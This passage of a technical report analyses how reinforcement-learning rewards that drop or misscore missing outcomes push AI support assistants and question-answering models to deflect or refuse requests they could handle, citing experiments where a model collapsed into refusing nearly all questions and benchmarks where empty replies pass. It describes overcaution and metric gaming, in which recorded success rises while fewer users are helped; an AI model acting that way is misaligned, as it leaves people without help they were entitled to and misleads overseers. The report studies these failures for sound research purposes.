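An invented example shows how these rules affect users. Suppose 100 people write to the phone company, 60 with easy requests, 30 with medium ones and 10 with hard ones. If the assistant tries, it solves 90% of the easy requests, 60% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones. Of the users it deflects, 20% get their problem solved elsewhere.

| Requests the assistant attempts | Recorded successes | Recorded success rate | Solved elsewhere | Users helped, out of 100 |
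| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 75 of 100 | 75% | None | 75 |
| Easy and medium | 72 of 90 | 80% | 2 of 10 | 74 |
| Easy only | 54 of 60 | 90% | 8 of 40 | 62 |

The company's dashboard shows steady progress from 75% to 90%, while 13 fewer people get help. Twelve of the 13 are lost by deflecting the thirty medium requests. Deflecting the ten hard ones loses only one, because the assistant would have solved three of them and two users find help anyway.

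A baseline equal to the mean recorded outcome pushes the assistant along this path. At 0.75, it already discourages attempts at both medium and hard requests. As those attempts drop out of the data, the mean rises towards 0.90, and medium requests fall further below the baseline even though the assistant is no worse at them.

Now suppose that deflected users reach human staff who solve 95% of their problems. If the assistant deflects the ten hard requests, the number of users helped rises to 81.5, and the recorded success rate is 80%, as before. The company could not tell the harmful version from the helpful one using only the assistant's own record. The value *v* must include a deduction for staff time and the wait, because a 95% success rate alone would justify handing over all 100 requests, including the easy ones. If that deduction is 0.25, *v* falls to 0.70 and the assistant should keep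 the easy requests.

Jha and colleagues ran a similar experiment on exam questions. They trained two small models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as an option. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the score for "I don't know" between runs. The table below shows the results for the larger model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is computed from their figures.

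| Deflection score *c* | Correct, of all questions | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct, of questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 61% |
| 0.375 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 67% |
| 0.65 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |

Accuracy on the answered questions rises by about 21 points, while the number of correct answers falls by a fifth. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which may be a lot for a medical question.

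The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, switched from answering to declining much more abruptly. It answered every question at *c* = 0.25, declined 78% of them at 0.50 and declined all of them at 0.65. It got a little under half the questions right to begin with, so this is roughly what one would expect of a model that can't tell which questions it will get right and answers only when its average chance of being right exceeds *c*.

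Cursor's editor is a milder case. After training with Cursor's chosen deflection score, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). The higher acceptance rate probably did reflect a better product here, because programmers lose nothing by seeing fewer bad suggestions.

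### Several replies to the same request

GRPO may avoid rewarding deflection because its baseline comes from replies to the same request, but this depends on how training handles the deflections in each group.

Suppose the model writes eight replies to a billing dispute. Five are attempts, of which three would succeed, and three are handoffs. If the software removes the handoffs, the average reward of the remaining five is 0.6. Each success is 0.4 above that average and each failure is 0.6 below it, so the differences sum to 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6, which is zero. They sum to zero in every group. Training on these five replies therefore teaches the model how to attempt the request but gives it no signal about whether to attempt it.

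If the software keeps the handoffs and scores them at *c*, the usual rule applies again, and the model shifts towards attempting when *q* exceeds *c*. Han and Hu show that including a reply in its own baseline only shrinks the update to a fixed fraction of its size, which is seven-eighths for a group of eight.

A developer can also end up between the two by accident, if the software skips the handoffs when it updates the model but leaves a placeholder score for them in the group's average. For a large group, the expected update is then about *p*(1 − *p*)²(*q* − *c*), where *c* is the placeholder. This update is weaker, but its direction still depends on whether *c* is above or below *q*.

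GRPO usually also divides each difference by the spread of scores within the group. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can override the deflection score. When attempts are so rare that a group of eight contains at most one, a lone attempt receives an adjusted score of about +2.6 if it succeeds and −2.6 if it fails, whatever *c* is. The model then learns to attempt when *q* exceeds one half. With *c* at 0.75, training would push it towards attempting the medium requests after all. With *c* at a sensible 0.2, training would push it away from attempting requests it solves 40% of the time.

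Removing deflections from the group can leave too few attempts to compare. If the model attempts a hard request 9% of the time, about five in six groups of eight responses contain fewer than two attempts. The model then stops improving on the requests it has learned to avoid. The remaining comparisons are also biased. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that when training keeps only groups with both successes and failures, it gives too little credit to a correct answer on a very hard prompt and too much on a very easy one.

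#### What happened with replies that ran too long

Developers of reasoning models have tried both dropping and scoring missing outcomes. These models write long solutions to maths and programming problems, and the training software cuts off any solution that reaches a length limit. A truncated solution often has no final answer to check, so its outcome is missing because of how much the model wrote. *DAPO* (2025) reports that such solutions get a punitive score by default, argues that this may confuse the model by penalising sound reasoning for its length, and tests leaving these solutions out of the update.

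By the algebra above, masking within a group should remove most of the pressure to finish on time, while scoring truncated replies as failures should keep it. Some results fit this prediction. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that negative scores for truncated replies made the model use its text more efficiently and preserved its ability to improve later with longer limits. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), masking worked better early in training, but in the final stage, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes), the model trained without masking gave shorter solutions and scored higher. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, found that masking led to longer replies under a 20,000-token limit but shorter ones under an 8,000-token limit. The 8,000-token result is harder to reconcile with the prediction,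 which suggests that the effect of masking depends on the kind of reply being masked as well as on the scoring.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which many good solutions hit the limit. Masking them all left too few replies in each group to compare, so the reward stopped improving, and nothing in the training loss pointed to the cause. The remedy was to raise the limit so those solutions could finish. The equivalent in a support service would be to find out what happened to the customer.

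#### Why deployment logs rarely allow it

A model can attempt a maths problem eight times and software can check every solution, but a customer with a disputed bill gets one reply, and the company can't rerun the conversation to see how a different reply would have turned out.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) notes that such services usually retrain on batches of logs collected over days or weeks, and that real users are generally unavailable during training. The paper instead fits a reward model to the logged results and uses it to score several candidate replies to each message. This restores the group of replies, but their scores are predictions, including the scores for deflections.

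Without a reward model, a company can average over similar requests, such as all disputes about lines cancelled in a shop. The assistant then no longer looks bad on those disputes merely because password resets are easier. But the messier disputes still fall below the category's average, so there is still an incentive to deflect them, though a smaller one.

### The penalty for drifting, and the rising baseline

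So far nothing stops the push, and an assistant would eventually deflect every request with *q* below *c*. In practice developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. It pulls the log-odds back towards their starting value with a force of *p*(1 − *p*) times *β* times the distance moved, where *β* is the strength of the penalty. The model settles where push and pull balance, and the shared factor cancels:

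**new odds = old odds × exp((_q_ − _c_)/_β_)**

Che and colleagues prove this result for answering and abstaining, on a slightly different scale. This report extends their result by replacing *c* with the baseline for dropped deflections.

Suppose the assistant in the 100-request example starts by attempting 90% of each kind of request, with *c* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.1. Its starting odds of attempting a request are 9. For a medium request, the multiplier is exp(−1.5), or 0.22, which lowers the odds to about 2 and the attempt rate to 67%. For a hard request, the multiplier is exp(−4.5), or 0.011, and the attempt rate falls to 9%. The attempt rate for easy requests rises to 98%. The mean recorded outcome is now about 0.82.

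If the company uses the new, higher mean as the baseline for its next round, the model may learn to deflect requests that it still answered after the first. How far this goes depends on which model the penalty uses as its reference.

| Stage | Easy attempted | Medium attempted | Hard attempted | Mean recorded outcome | Users helped, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.75 | 69.5 |
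| After round one | 98% | 67% | 9% | 0.82 | 69.1 |
| After round two, penalty still tied to the original model | 95% | 51% | 5% | 0.83 | 66.2 |
| After round two, penalty tied to the round-one model | 99% | 19% | Under 1% | 0.87 | 63.8 |

The users-helped column again includes the 20% of deflected users assumed to find help elsewhere. After round one it has barely changed, because the extra attempts at easy requests almost make up for the lost attempts at medium and hard ones. A company that checked on its users then would find little wrong. If the penalty stays tied to the original model, the recorded mean levels off at about 0.84 over further rounds, and the model attempts just under half of the medium requests. If each round starts afresh from the last model, the mean approaches 0.90 and the model ends up attempting almost no medium requests.

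These figures assume that the attempt rate for each request can change independently. A real model uses the same parameters for all requests, so training it to deflect hard ones can make it deflect easy ones too. Che and colleagues show that this effect can be severe when attempting everything scores worse on average than deflecting everything. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mix of trivia questions it could mostly answer and questions it mostly couldn't, and had it choose between answering and refusing at the start of each reply. On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer those questions, the model still got 94% to 97% right. When they removed only the rewards from the hard questions, the median stayed at almost 100%.

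The drift penalty didn't prevent the collapse, because its pull and the reward's opposing push both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*) and so weaken together. Meanwhile, the average reward rose because a model that refuses everything loses no points for errors. In a single run, a larger model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

Che and colleagues set their deflection score explicitly and built their mix of questions to trigger the effect. They didn't test refusals in free-form text, so the experiment is a warning about the mechanism, not an estimate of how often it occurs. Still, the rising baseline moves a service towards the threshold for collapse. In the example, attempting all 100 requests gives an average score of 0.75. A deflection score of 0.75 is right at the threshold, and the next round's 0.82 is above it.

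### When every handoff counts as a failure

Scoring every handoff as zero removes the reward for deflecting, but it also removes any reason to hand over a request that somebody else should handle. With *c* = 0, the push is *p*(1 − *p*)*q*, so training pushes the model to attempt a request even if its guess would be right only one time in twenty.

In the example with capable staff, the assistant then solves three of the ten hard requests, where the staff would have solved nine or ten. The loss may be larger, because a failed attempt scores no worse than an unsolved problem on this scale. A wrong credit can leave a customer with a second dispute, and a confident mistake about chest pain can do far more harm.

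Question-answering models show the same effect. In *KARL* (2026), training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else improved accuracy but eliminated abstention, and the models made many false claims. *TruthRL* (2025) gave wrong answers and admissions of ignorance the same negative score, and abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. When a group contains a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance but no correct answer, GRPO does not reinforce one over the other.

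A developer can make this mistake unintentionally. Jiang and colleagues give a formal example in which the assistant receives a reward only when an outcome such as a purchase or a resolved issue arrives. If a company applied that definition unchanged to its logs, the assistant would receive zero reward for a conversation with a transferred customer whose refund appears only in another system.

The table compares the rules on the 100 requests, assuming training runs to completion without a drift penalty. The last two columns count users helped, before subtracting the cost of staff time.

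| How training treats a deflection | Deflection score *c* | Requests attempted in the end | Helped, if 20% of deflected users find help | Helped, if staff solve 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores it as a failure, or drops it with a baseline of zero | 0 | All 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Drops it, with the mean recorded outcome as baseline | 0.75, then rising | The 60 easy ones | 62 | 92 |
| Drops it, with a per-request baseline | *q(x)* | About 90, as at the start | 69.5 | 77 |
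| Scores it as a success | 1 | None | 20 | 95 |
| Scores it at its true value | *v* | All 100 in the first case, none in the second | 75 | 95 |

A service scores a deflection as a success whenever it logs a referral followed by silence as a resolution. The rules fall in nearly opposite orders in the two right-hand columns, so no single treatment of missing outcomes is safe for every service. One fixed number is also unsafe within a service that sometimes refuses people outright and sometimes hands them to an expert, because *v* differs so much between the two.

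One refinement lets the score for abstaining vary from request to request. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains a model that answers questions by searching. The basic reward for abstaining is one minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, with a further adjustment if it abstains too much or too little. Ignoring that adjustment, and if the estimate is right, the model gains from answering when its chance of being correct exceeds one half. Applied to the 100 requests, this rule would have the assistant answer the easy and medium ones and deflect the hard ones, which would help 74 users if the deflected users get no further help from staff and 81.5 if capable staff take over. But the reward depends on the model's ability and not on the user's alternatives, so the assistant would earn the same reward for sending away a customer with a billing agent waiting as for sending away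 a customer with the same request and nobody else to ask.

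## What a reward model learns from the gaps, and how the gaps grow

A developer who trains the assistant with a reward model needs a predicted score for every reply, even if the reply transferred the user to a billing agent and nobody recorded the result.

If the assistant attempted all 100 requests in the earlier example, the reward model's training data would contain 75 successes, 25 failures and no deflections. The reward model can learn that attempts at hard requests succeed 30% of the time. It has no examples of deflecting them, so it may score a deflection at the average outcome in its training data, which is 0.75. If the software then writes several candidate replies and picks the one with the highest score, it will choose a handoff over a typical attempt on hard requests (0.75 to 0.3) and medium requests (0.75 to 0.6). If 20% of deflected users find help elsewhere, 62 people in 100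 get their problem solved instead of 75, the same loss that a baseline equal to the mean outcome produced.

A per-request baseline doesn't help here, because the reward model's scores put deflections back into the comparison, and a handoff at 0.75 scores much higher than attempts at the same request. The best protection is a reward model that can tell a correct credit from a wrong one, because a good attempt might then score 0.9 and beat the handoff. But the reward model is probably worst at judging attempts on hard requests.

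The figure of 0.75 is also only one guess that fits the data. A reward model that based its scores mainly on the request would give the handoff 0.3, the same as an attempt. One that had learned to score calm, tidy replies highly might give it 0.9. The data can't rule out any of these scores, because no recorded outcome followed a deflection.

De-Arteaga and colleagues encountered this kind of extrapolation with calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and only for those calls could the researchers see whether a child was later placed outside the home. A model trained on the investigated calls predicted fairly low risk for the calls that staff confidently dismissed, so its predictions looked sensible. The researchers then altered the data so that every call without a very high chance of investigation counted as correctly dismissed.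 With the altered data, the model's predictions for the dismissed calls were poor, and a test on the investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem.

### Filling in the blanks

A developer can avoid this guesswork by putting a value in the empty field. Medical researchers often record patients who never had the laboratory test for a disease as not having it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies how this affects a model trained on the records. If 20% of a group are ill and doctors test a random quarter of them all, the records show 5% ill. The model therefore learns partly who is ill and partly whom doctors test.

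In one of Chang and Wiens's simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and the group with half as much illness got twice as many tests. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model that counted untested patients as healthy scored 0.657, and one trained only on tested patients scored 0.815. The researchers' own method gives each untested patient a provisional probability of illness, then revises it using the patient's chance of being tested. It scored 0.787, with smaller differences in accuracy between the groups.

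Leaving out the untested patients isn't always best, though. Chang and Wiens also tried to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in 5,301 hospital patients. Nearly all of them had been tested, so they hid some of the results according to simulated testing rules. Their method did better than training only on the patients whose results weren't hidden.

The same arithmetic applies to the phone company in the earlier example. After one round of training, its assistant attempted only 9% of hard requests and solved 30% of those. The table shows what happens if the company fills in the other 91%.

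| Value given to a deflection | Higher score on a hard request | Apparent success rate, all hard requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure (0) | Attempt | 3% |
| Success (1) | Deflection | 94% |
| Unknown (anywhere from 0 to 1) | Can't be settled | Between 3% and 94% |
| True result, if 20% find help elsewhere | Attempt | 21% |

The last column matters because a reward model may not cleanly separate the effect of the request from the effect of the reply. If deflections are counted as failures, the model may learn that hard requests go badly whatever the assistant does, and underrate good attempts at them. Counting deflections as successes makes the company's worst category appear to be its best.

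The medical comparison is limited because a customer's outcome depends on whether the assistant tried to help or passed her on, while testing a patient doesn't change whether she has the disease. Results from tested patients are therefore informative about similar untested ones. Records of the assistant's attempts can help a company estimate how often the assistant would have solved the requests it deflected, but they don't show what the billing agent did.

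Treating a missing result as unknown is more honest. When Chen and colleagues can't determine a model's exact error rate, they calculate the range of values that fit the data. Suppose the company follows up on ten deflected customers, reaches four and finds that one got her money back. Between one and seven of the ten then had their problem solved. An attempt would have solved three, so the follow-up still doesn't show which choice was better. The training software still requires a single number. If the developer uses the bottom of the range, she counts the missing results as failures again, and if she uses the top, she counts them as successes.

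De-Arteaga and colleagues fill in some missing outcomes with expert judgement. They assume that if staff almost always dismiss a certain kind of call, staff are right, and they enter the result that staff expected. This might work for an assistant if experienced billing agents agreed that it could not settle a certain kind of dispute. The method assumes that the experts agree because of their expertise, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions to future work. It would be a mistake to use the assistant's own consistency in the same way, since an assistant that always hands over shop cancellations may do so only because earlier training discouraged it from trying.

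### The users who write back

Some deflected users write back, but as with referrals, they aren't typical, so their results may not be enough to keep the reward model accurate. In an invented example, 20 of 100 deflected customers got their problem solved elsewhere.

| Customers the company hears from | Solved | Not solved | Apparent success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100, if it could reach them | 20 | 80 | 20% |
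| Those who answer a friendly follow-up message | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Those who come back to complain or ask again | 1 | 24 | 4% |

Satisfied customers are more likely to answer the follow-up message in this example, so a reward model trained on the replies would score deflection at 0.56, higher than attempting a hard request. A model trained on the returning customers would score deflection at 0.04 and might train the assistant to attempt requests that a person should handle. Some apparently good results are recorded before there is any outcome to measure. For example, a customer may thank the assistant for transferring her while she is still in the queue, before anybody has looked at her bill.

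Statisticians often correct for uneven response by giving more weight to answers from groups that respond less often. If customers with old accounts answer half as often as others, each of their answers counts double. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such weighting generally fails when selection depends on something that is missing from the data and also predicts the result. That is the case here, since two customers may have identical conversations with the assistant, but one writes back because the billing agent never called her. The company would have no basis in the conversations for weighting the two customers differently.

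### From one round to the next

Each new round of training uses logs from the assistant that the previous round produced. In the earlier example, where the drift penalty restarts each round, the assistant attempted 90% of hard requests before training, 9% after one round and about 0.06% after two. Out of 10,000 hard requests, the company would get 9,000 results before training, about 900 after one round and about 6 after two.

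Now suppose the company gives the assistant access to the shops' records, so that it could solve 80% of these disputes instead of 30%. The assistant attempts only six of the next 10,000, and about five of those attempts succeed. If the reward model still trains on the old logs, the six new results are outnumbered by about 9,900 older ones that average 30%, so its prediction barely changes. If the company discards the old logs, the reward model has only six examples of attempts at hard requests, and its predictions are again close to guesses.

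Even if the reward model's scores reflected the improvement, the assistant might not return to attempting hard requests. The mean recorded outcome has risen to 0.87 by then, because the assistant now attempts mostly easy requests. If handoffs get a score near that mean, an attempt with an 80% chance of success still scores lower than a handoff that helps one customer in five. At a 95% chance, training would make attempts more likely again, but slowly. Each round would slightly more than double the odds of an attempt, and with odds this low the assistant would need about ten more rounds to attempt half of the hard requests again, compared with the two rounds it took to give them up.

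The assistant also gets little practice. Training improves attempts by comparing better ones with worse ones, and six attempts leave almost nothing to compare. The assistant may still keep the skill it already had. The small model that Che and colleagues trained into refusing still got nearly all of the easier questions right when they forced it to answer. Practice on easier disputes may also carry over to harder ones.

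### When a decision rule stops accepting

Mathematicians have proved some of this for simpler decision-makers, such as a bank that learns about borrowers only by lending to them. Kilbertus and colleagues simulate a new bank that makes a profit if customers repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank lends to everyone above a cut-off credit score, trains a model on the repayments and uses the model to set its next rule. When the first cut-off was 650 or more, the bank's decisions were essentially useless however much data it collected. Some lower starting cut-offs led to nearly the best possible rule.

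They then prove that repeated retraining may not correct a bank's lending rule that starts out too strict. If each new rule accepts only people the previous rule would have accepted, the bank can never reach the best rule, which would lend to some people it now rejects. Some common learning methods work this way because they change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If every accepted borrower repays, the rule makes no errors on that data, which leaves out the good borrowers the bank rejected. An assistant that attempts only what it always gets right would likewise give its developer records with no errors.

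The bank can do much better if it keeps some chance of accepting every kind of applicant. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that it can then, in principle, find the best rule from its own records by giving more weight to results that were less likely to be seen. A loan to someone who had a one-in-ten chance of approval counts ten times. The estimates get very noisy when the chances are tiny, and in the phone company's case each attempt at a hard request would have to stand for nearly 1,800 requests. In an experiment with rearrest records from Florida, rules that kept some chance of release did slightly worse than fixed cut-offs at first, but were ahead in total after about 100 of the 200 rounds.

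Wei (2021) examines when such continued learning is worth the losses it may bring. He considers a stream of applicants who all have the same unknown chance of success. Each acceptance brings a gain or a loss and adds one result to the record. If the decision-maker values future gains less than present ones, the best policy is to accept applicants as long as their observed success rate stays above a cut-off, and to stop for good once it falls below. The cut-off is lenient at first, when the decision-maker learns a lot from each result, and Wei works out how quickly it tightens as results accumulate. After the decision-maker stops, the record never changes again, so a run of bad luck can permanently end the acceptance of good applicants, even under the best policy.

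Wei proves that a decision-maker who cares only about the average result over an unlimited future should instead always keep some chance of accepting, however bad the record looks, because any short-term losses from learning become negligible in the long run. The theorem doesn't determine how large that chance should be. A company that cares mainly about next month's figures therefore has more reason to let its assistant give up on a category than one that expects to run the service for years.

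### Which assumptions hold for a language model

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it seldom rules out an attempt completely, and the proof about fixed cut-offs doesn't strictly apply to it. The proof comes closer to applying when the software always picks the candidate reply with the highest predicted score, as in the reward-model example. In practice, six attempts in 10,000 aren't much better than none.

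Kilbertus and colleagues also assume that decisions don't depend on anything relevant that is missing from the records. An assistant probably meets this condition better than a judge. It decides from text and account data that the service can log, plus some randomness, whereas a judge may be swayed by how a defendant looks in court. But this only helps with the results of attempts. After a handoff, the customers who write back may still differ from those who don't.

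Kilbertus and Wei both assume that every rejection has the same value, which they set to zero. Of their assumptions, this one fits conversational AI worst, because the value of a deflection depends on who takes over. A rule that is best for their bank can therefore be badly wrong for a support service.

Wei's applicants also have a fixed chance of success. That makes stopping safer, because a correct decision to stop stays correct. But an assistant can get a better model or access to new records, so it may be able to solve a category in June that it was right to hand over in March.

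Wei's 2021 solution runs a separate policy for each type of applicant, so giving up on one type doesn't affect the others. A language model uses one policy for all questions, which is why the hard questions in Che and colleagues' experiment led the model to refuse easy ones.

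## What has been observed in language models

To test whether missing outcomes teach an assistant to deflect, a developer could train two copies of the same model in a simulated phone company. Both copies would handle the same billing disputes and get the same rewards for their attempts. A simulated billing agent would take over after each handoff, so the software could always record whether the customer got her refund. It would use that result to score one copy's handoffs. For the other copy, it would discard the result and treat the handoff as a real service might, for example by excluding the handoff and using the mean recorded outcome as the baseline.

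The developer would then give both copies new disputes that an attempt would settle more often than a handoff. If the copy trained without the results hands over more of them, the missing results are the cause, because the copies differ in no other way. A second run with a baseline of zero would make the test stricter. According to the algebra, the copy trained without the results would then attempt disputes it should hand over. If training generally made models cautious, that caution would appear in both runs.

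The test needs two copies of one model because different models already deflect at very different rates. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) used simple two-way prediction tasks to estimate the point at which models switch from deciding for themselves to escalating. That point differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5, and by 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. If a company's new assistant hands over more customers than its old one, the outcome data may not be the cause.

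Brief searches of the research literature found no experiment of this kind, but they were too few to rule one out, and a company could have run one without publishing it. The nearest case is probably Cursor's coding agent, whose developers first discarded its broken tool calls and later scored them. That is half of the experiment described above, but a broken tool call is not a deflection, and the developers did not train a second copy alongside the first.

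### Outcome training without missing outcomes

A related failure appears in agents that have to gather information before they answer. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a medical task in which it reads a short case description, questions a simulated patient and chooses an answer. The outcome-based reward rose during training, but the model's questions did not draw out more new facts, and in some runs they drew out fewer.

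To see how much the model relied on the patient, the researchers replaced every patient reply with "Unknown". Before training, this lowered the model's score from 41.25 to 30.5. After training, it lowered the score from 61 to 55.5, a drop about half as large.

Zou and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. A good question earns reward only if the model uses the reply well. A model that uses replies badly gets little reward for asking, so it learns to ask less and then has fewer useful replies to learn from. Similarly, an assistant that stops attempting hard disputes stops getting results from them. However, no outcomes were missing here, because the software could check the model's answer in every case. The model also drifted towards relying on its first impression rather than referring the patient elsewhere.

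*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models handling both images and text learned to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests when the reward treated answering and refusing unevenly. This supports only the second half of the argument, that scoring deflections too highly produces too many of them. Because the imbalance was in the reward itself, the result doesn't show that missing outcomes raise the score.

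### A grader that passes inaction

Researchers who train customer-service agents often use *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated conversations with an airline or an online shop. A language model plays the customer, who might want to change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, follows the company's written policy and uses tools to look up or change the reservation. At the end, the grading software compares the company's database with the correct final state.

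Some of the customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should decline, so the correct final state of the database is its starting state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged. Such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

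The tool that transfers a customer to a human agent doesn't change the database either. On an impossible task, the database check therefore gives the same result for an agent that reads the policy and explains it, one that transfers the customer at once and one that never replies. Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. When the correct answer was "N/A", the language model used as a grader accepted an empty reply.

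τ-bench's designers specified the correct final state for every task, so strictly speaking it has no missing outcomes, but it does not check how the agent reached that state. A live service that counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying, as Intercom does in some cases, can make the same mistake with far less information about what should have happened.

The 38% matters more if a developer uses the grader as a reward. Inaction scores 1 on the impossible tasks and 0 on the others, so a model that can tell them apart should learn to decline only the impossible ones. For a model that can't, inaction earns 0.38 on average, so attempting the tasks is worthwhile only if it earns more than that. An agent that passes 35% of the tasks is close to the point at which Che and colleagues' small model began refusing almost everything. The comparison is loose, because the GPT-4o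 agent's 35% may include some impossible tasks that it correctly declined. Newer models also pass more of the tasks, and retail is not a concern because inaction earns only 0.06 there.

#### What later versions changed

Sierra, the benchmark's developer, has since included corrections from users in a new release, τ³-bench. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares the files from June 2025 with those from March 2026 and finds substantive changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The changes affect the simulated customers' instructions, the reference actions and the checks on the result. The written policies for the airline and the shop are identical in both versions. These counts don't show how many tasks an inactive agent would still pass. A correction to the reference actions could make an impossible task possible, or the reverse, and a benchmark should contain some requests the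 agent has to decline.

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks, dropping those with wrong answer keys, vague instructions or dates in the past. Its listed reasons for removal do not include passing by inaction, so the cleaned set may still contain tasks that an empty reply would pass.

A better remedy is to pair each impossible task with a possible one. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) does this with 96 blocked retail tasks, some of which lack an ordinary prerequisite while others require two incompatible results. Each is paired with a task the agent can complete, and the study measures how often agents wrongly give up on these possible tasks. An agent that always declines might look good on the blocked tasks, but it would fail all 96 possible ones. The same pairing would suit the missing experiment because it separates justified deflections from unjustified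 ones.

#### Training a support agent on these tasks

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues trained two models on the original airline tasks and tested them on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench as they were before Sierra's corrections. With the best rewards, the smaller model's pass rate rose from 63.8% to 66.7% and the larger one's from 58.0% to 69.5%.

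The reward for the whole conversation depended on the final database, so a model could earn it on impossible tasks by doing nothing. The researchers also tried rewards for single turns. They first gave 0.1 for any change to the database that was not in the reference solution, then switched this to −0.1 because such changes occurred mostly in failed conversations. A turn with only a message scored zero, so the revised scheme slightly favoured talking over acting. The exactly correct action still earned 1, so the scheme didn't favour inaction when the model could identify that action.

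A pass rate alone can't show whether the models learned to solve more of the possible tasks or to decline more of the impossible ones, so the two kinds need separate pass rates. A model trained only on airline tasks passed 77.4% of the retail tasks, which is some evidence against a large shift towards inaction. If impossible tasks are as rare in that version of the retail set as in the original, most of those passes required the model to change something. In the one conversation the paper describes in detail, the trained model also cancelled the right booking, whereas the untrained model had tried to cancel the wrong one.

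### A filter that checked only the answers

Stoianov and colleagues studied T-Tech's live support agent for a refer-a-friend programme. At one stage they removed bad answers from the training data but left deflections unchecked, and they measured how the model's choices changed. They did not reward the agent for solving customers' problems, so the study can't directly test the effect of missing outcomes.

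The researchers had GPT-5.5 act as the support agent in real logged conversations, then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, to imitate it. GPT-5.5 sometimes made claims that its sources didn't support, so the researchers used an automatic judge to check its text answers and dropped the conversations with flagged ones. Conversations that GPT-5.5 ended by passing the customer on without any text stayed in the data because the judge had nothing to check.

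They tested the resulting models on 500 conversations that a human operator had taken over after the company's old bot failed to finish them. Filtering reduced the share of text answers that the judge flagged from 19.5% to 13.6%. It also reduced the share of conversations in which the model gave a text answer.

| What the model did | GPT-5.5, the model it imitated | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
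| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered in text | 70.9% | 70.5% | 60.2% |
| Asked a clarifying question | 7.3% | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Transferred the customer to a human operator | 10.5% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Returned the conversation to general routing | 11.3% | 15.2% | 22.9% |

Transfers to human operators barely changed. About three quarters of the lost answers became exits to general routing, and the rest became clarifying questions. The exit is meant for customers who change the subject or whose last message contains no usable request. It also counts as a handoff here, because another system takes over. The benchmark stops after one reply, so it can't show whether general routing helped these customers.

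The trained model's share of text answers fell by ten points, probably more than it would have if the model had simply copied the mix of replies in its training data. If the judge flagged about 16% of GPT-5.5's text answers in the training conversations, as it did on the benchmark, filtering would have lowered the share of text answers in the data only from about 73% to 69%. One possible reason for the larger drop is that GPT-5.5 made most of its errors on certain kinds of request, so the examples of those requests that remained after filtering were mostly exits. The study doesn't break the results down by kind of request.

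There are other explanations. The researchers had added artificial examples that taught the model to exit when a search kept returning nothing, and these may have had more influence once the filter had removed some ordinary answers. A smaller training set may also have an effect by itself. When the researchers trained on a random half of the unfiltered data, text answers fell to 51.9%, and both exits and transfers rose.

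The extra exits were not clearly mistakes either. A second automatic judge assessed whether each reply addressed what the customer needed, and the share that did rose slightly with filtering, from 78.3% to 80.4%. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that checking only answers can shift a model towards deflecting, but not that the shift hurt customers.

#### What the rewards changed

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-27B, starting from the original model rather than the imitator. They compared several rewards built from two measures. *Precision* is the share of a reply's factual claims that the agent's retrieved evidence supports. *Coverage* is how much of a human operator's reply to the same customer the agent reproduces, counting only claims the agent could have verified.

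| Training | Text answers flagged | Replies that address the need | Conversations answered in text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Reward for precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Reward for precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |
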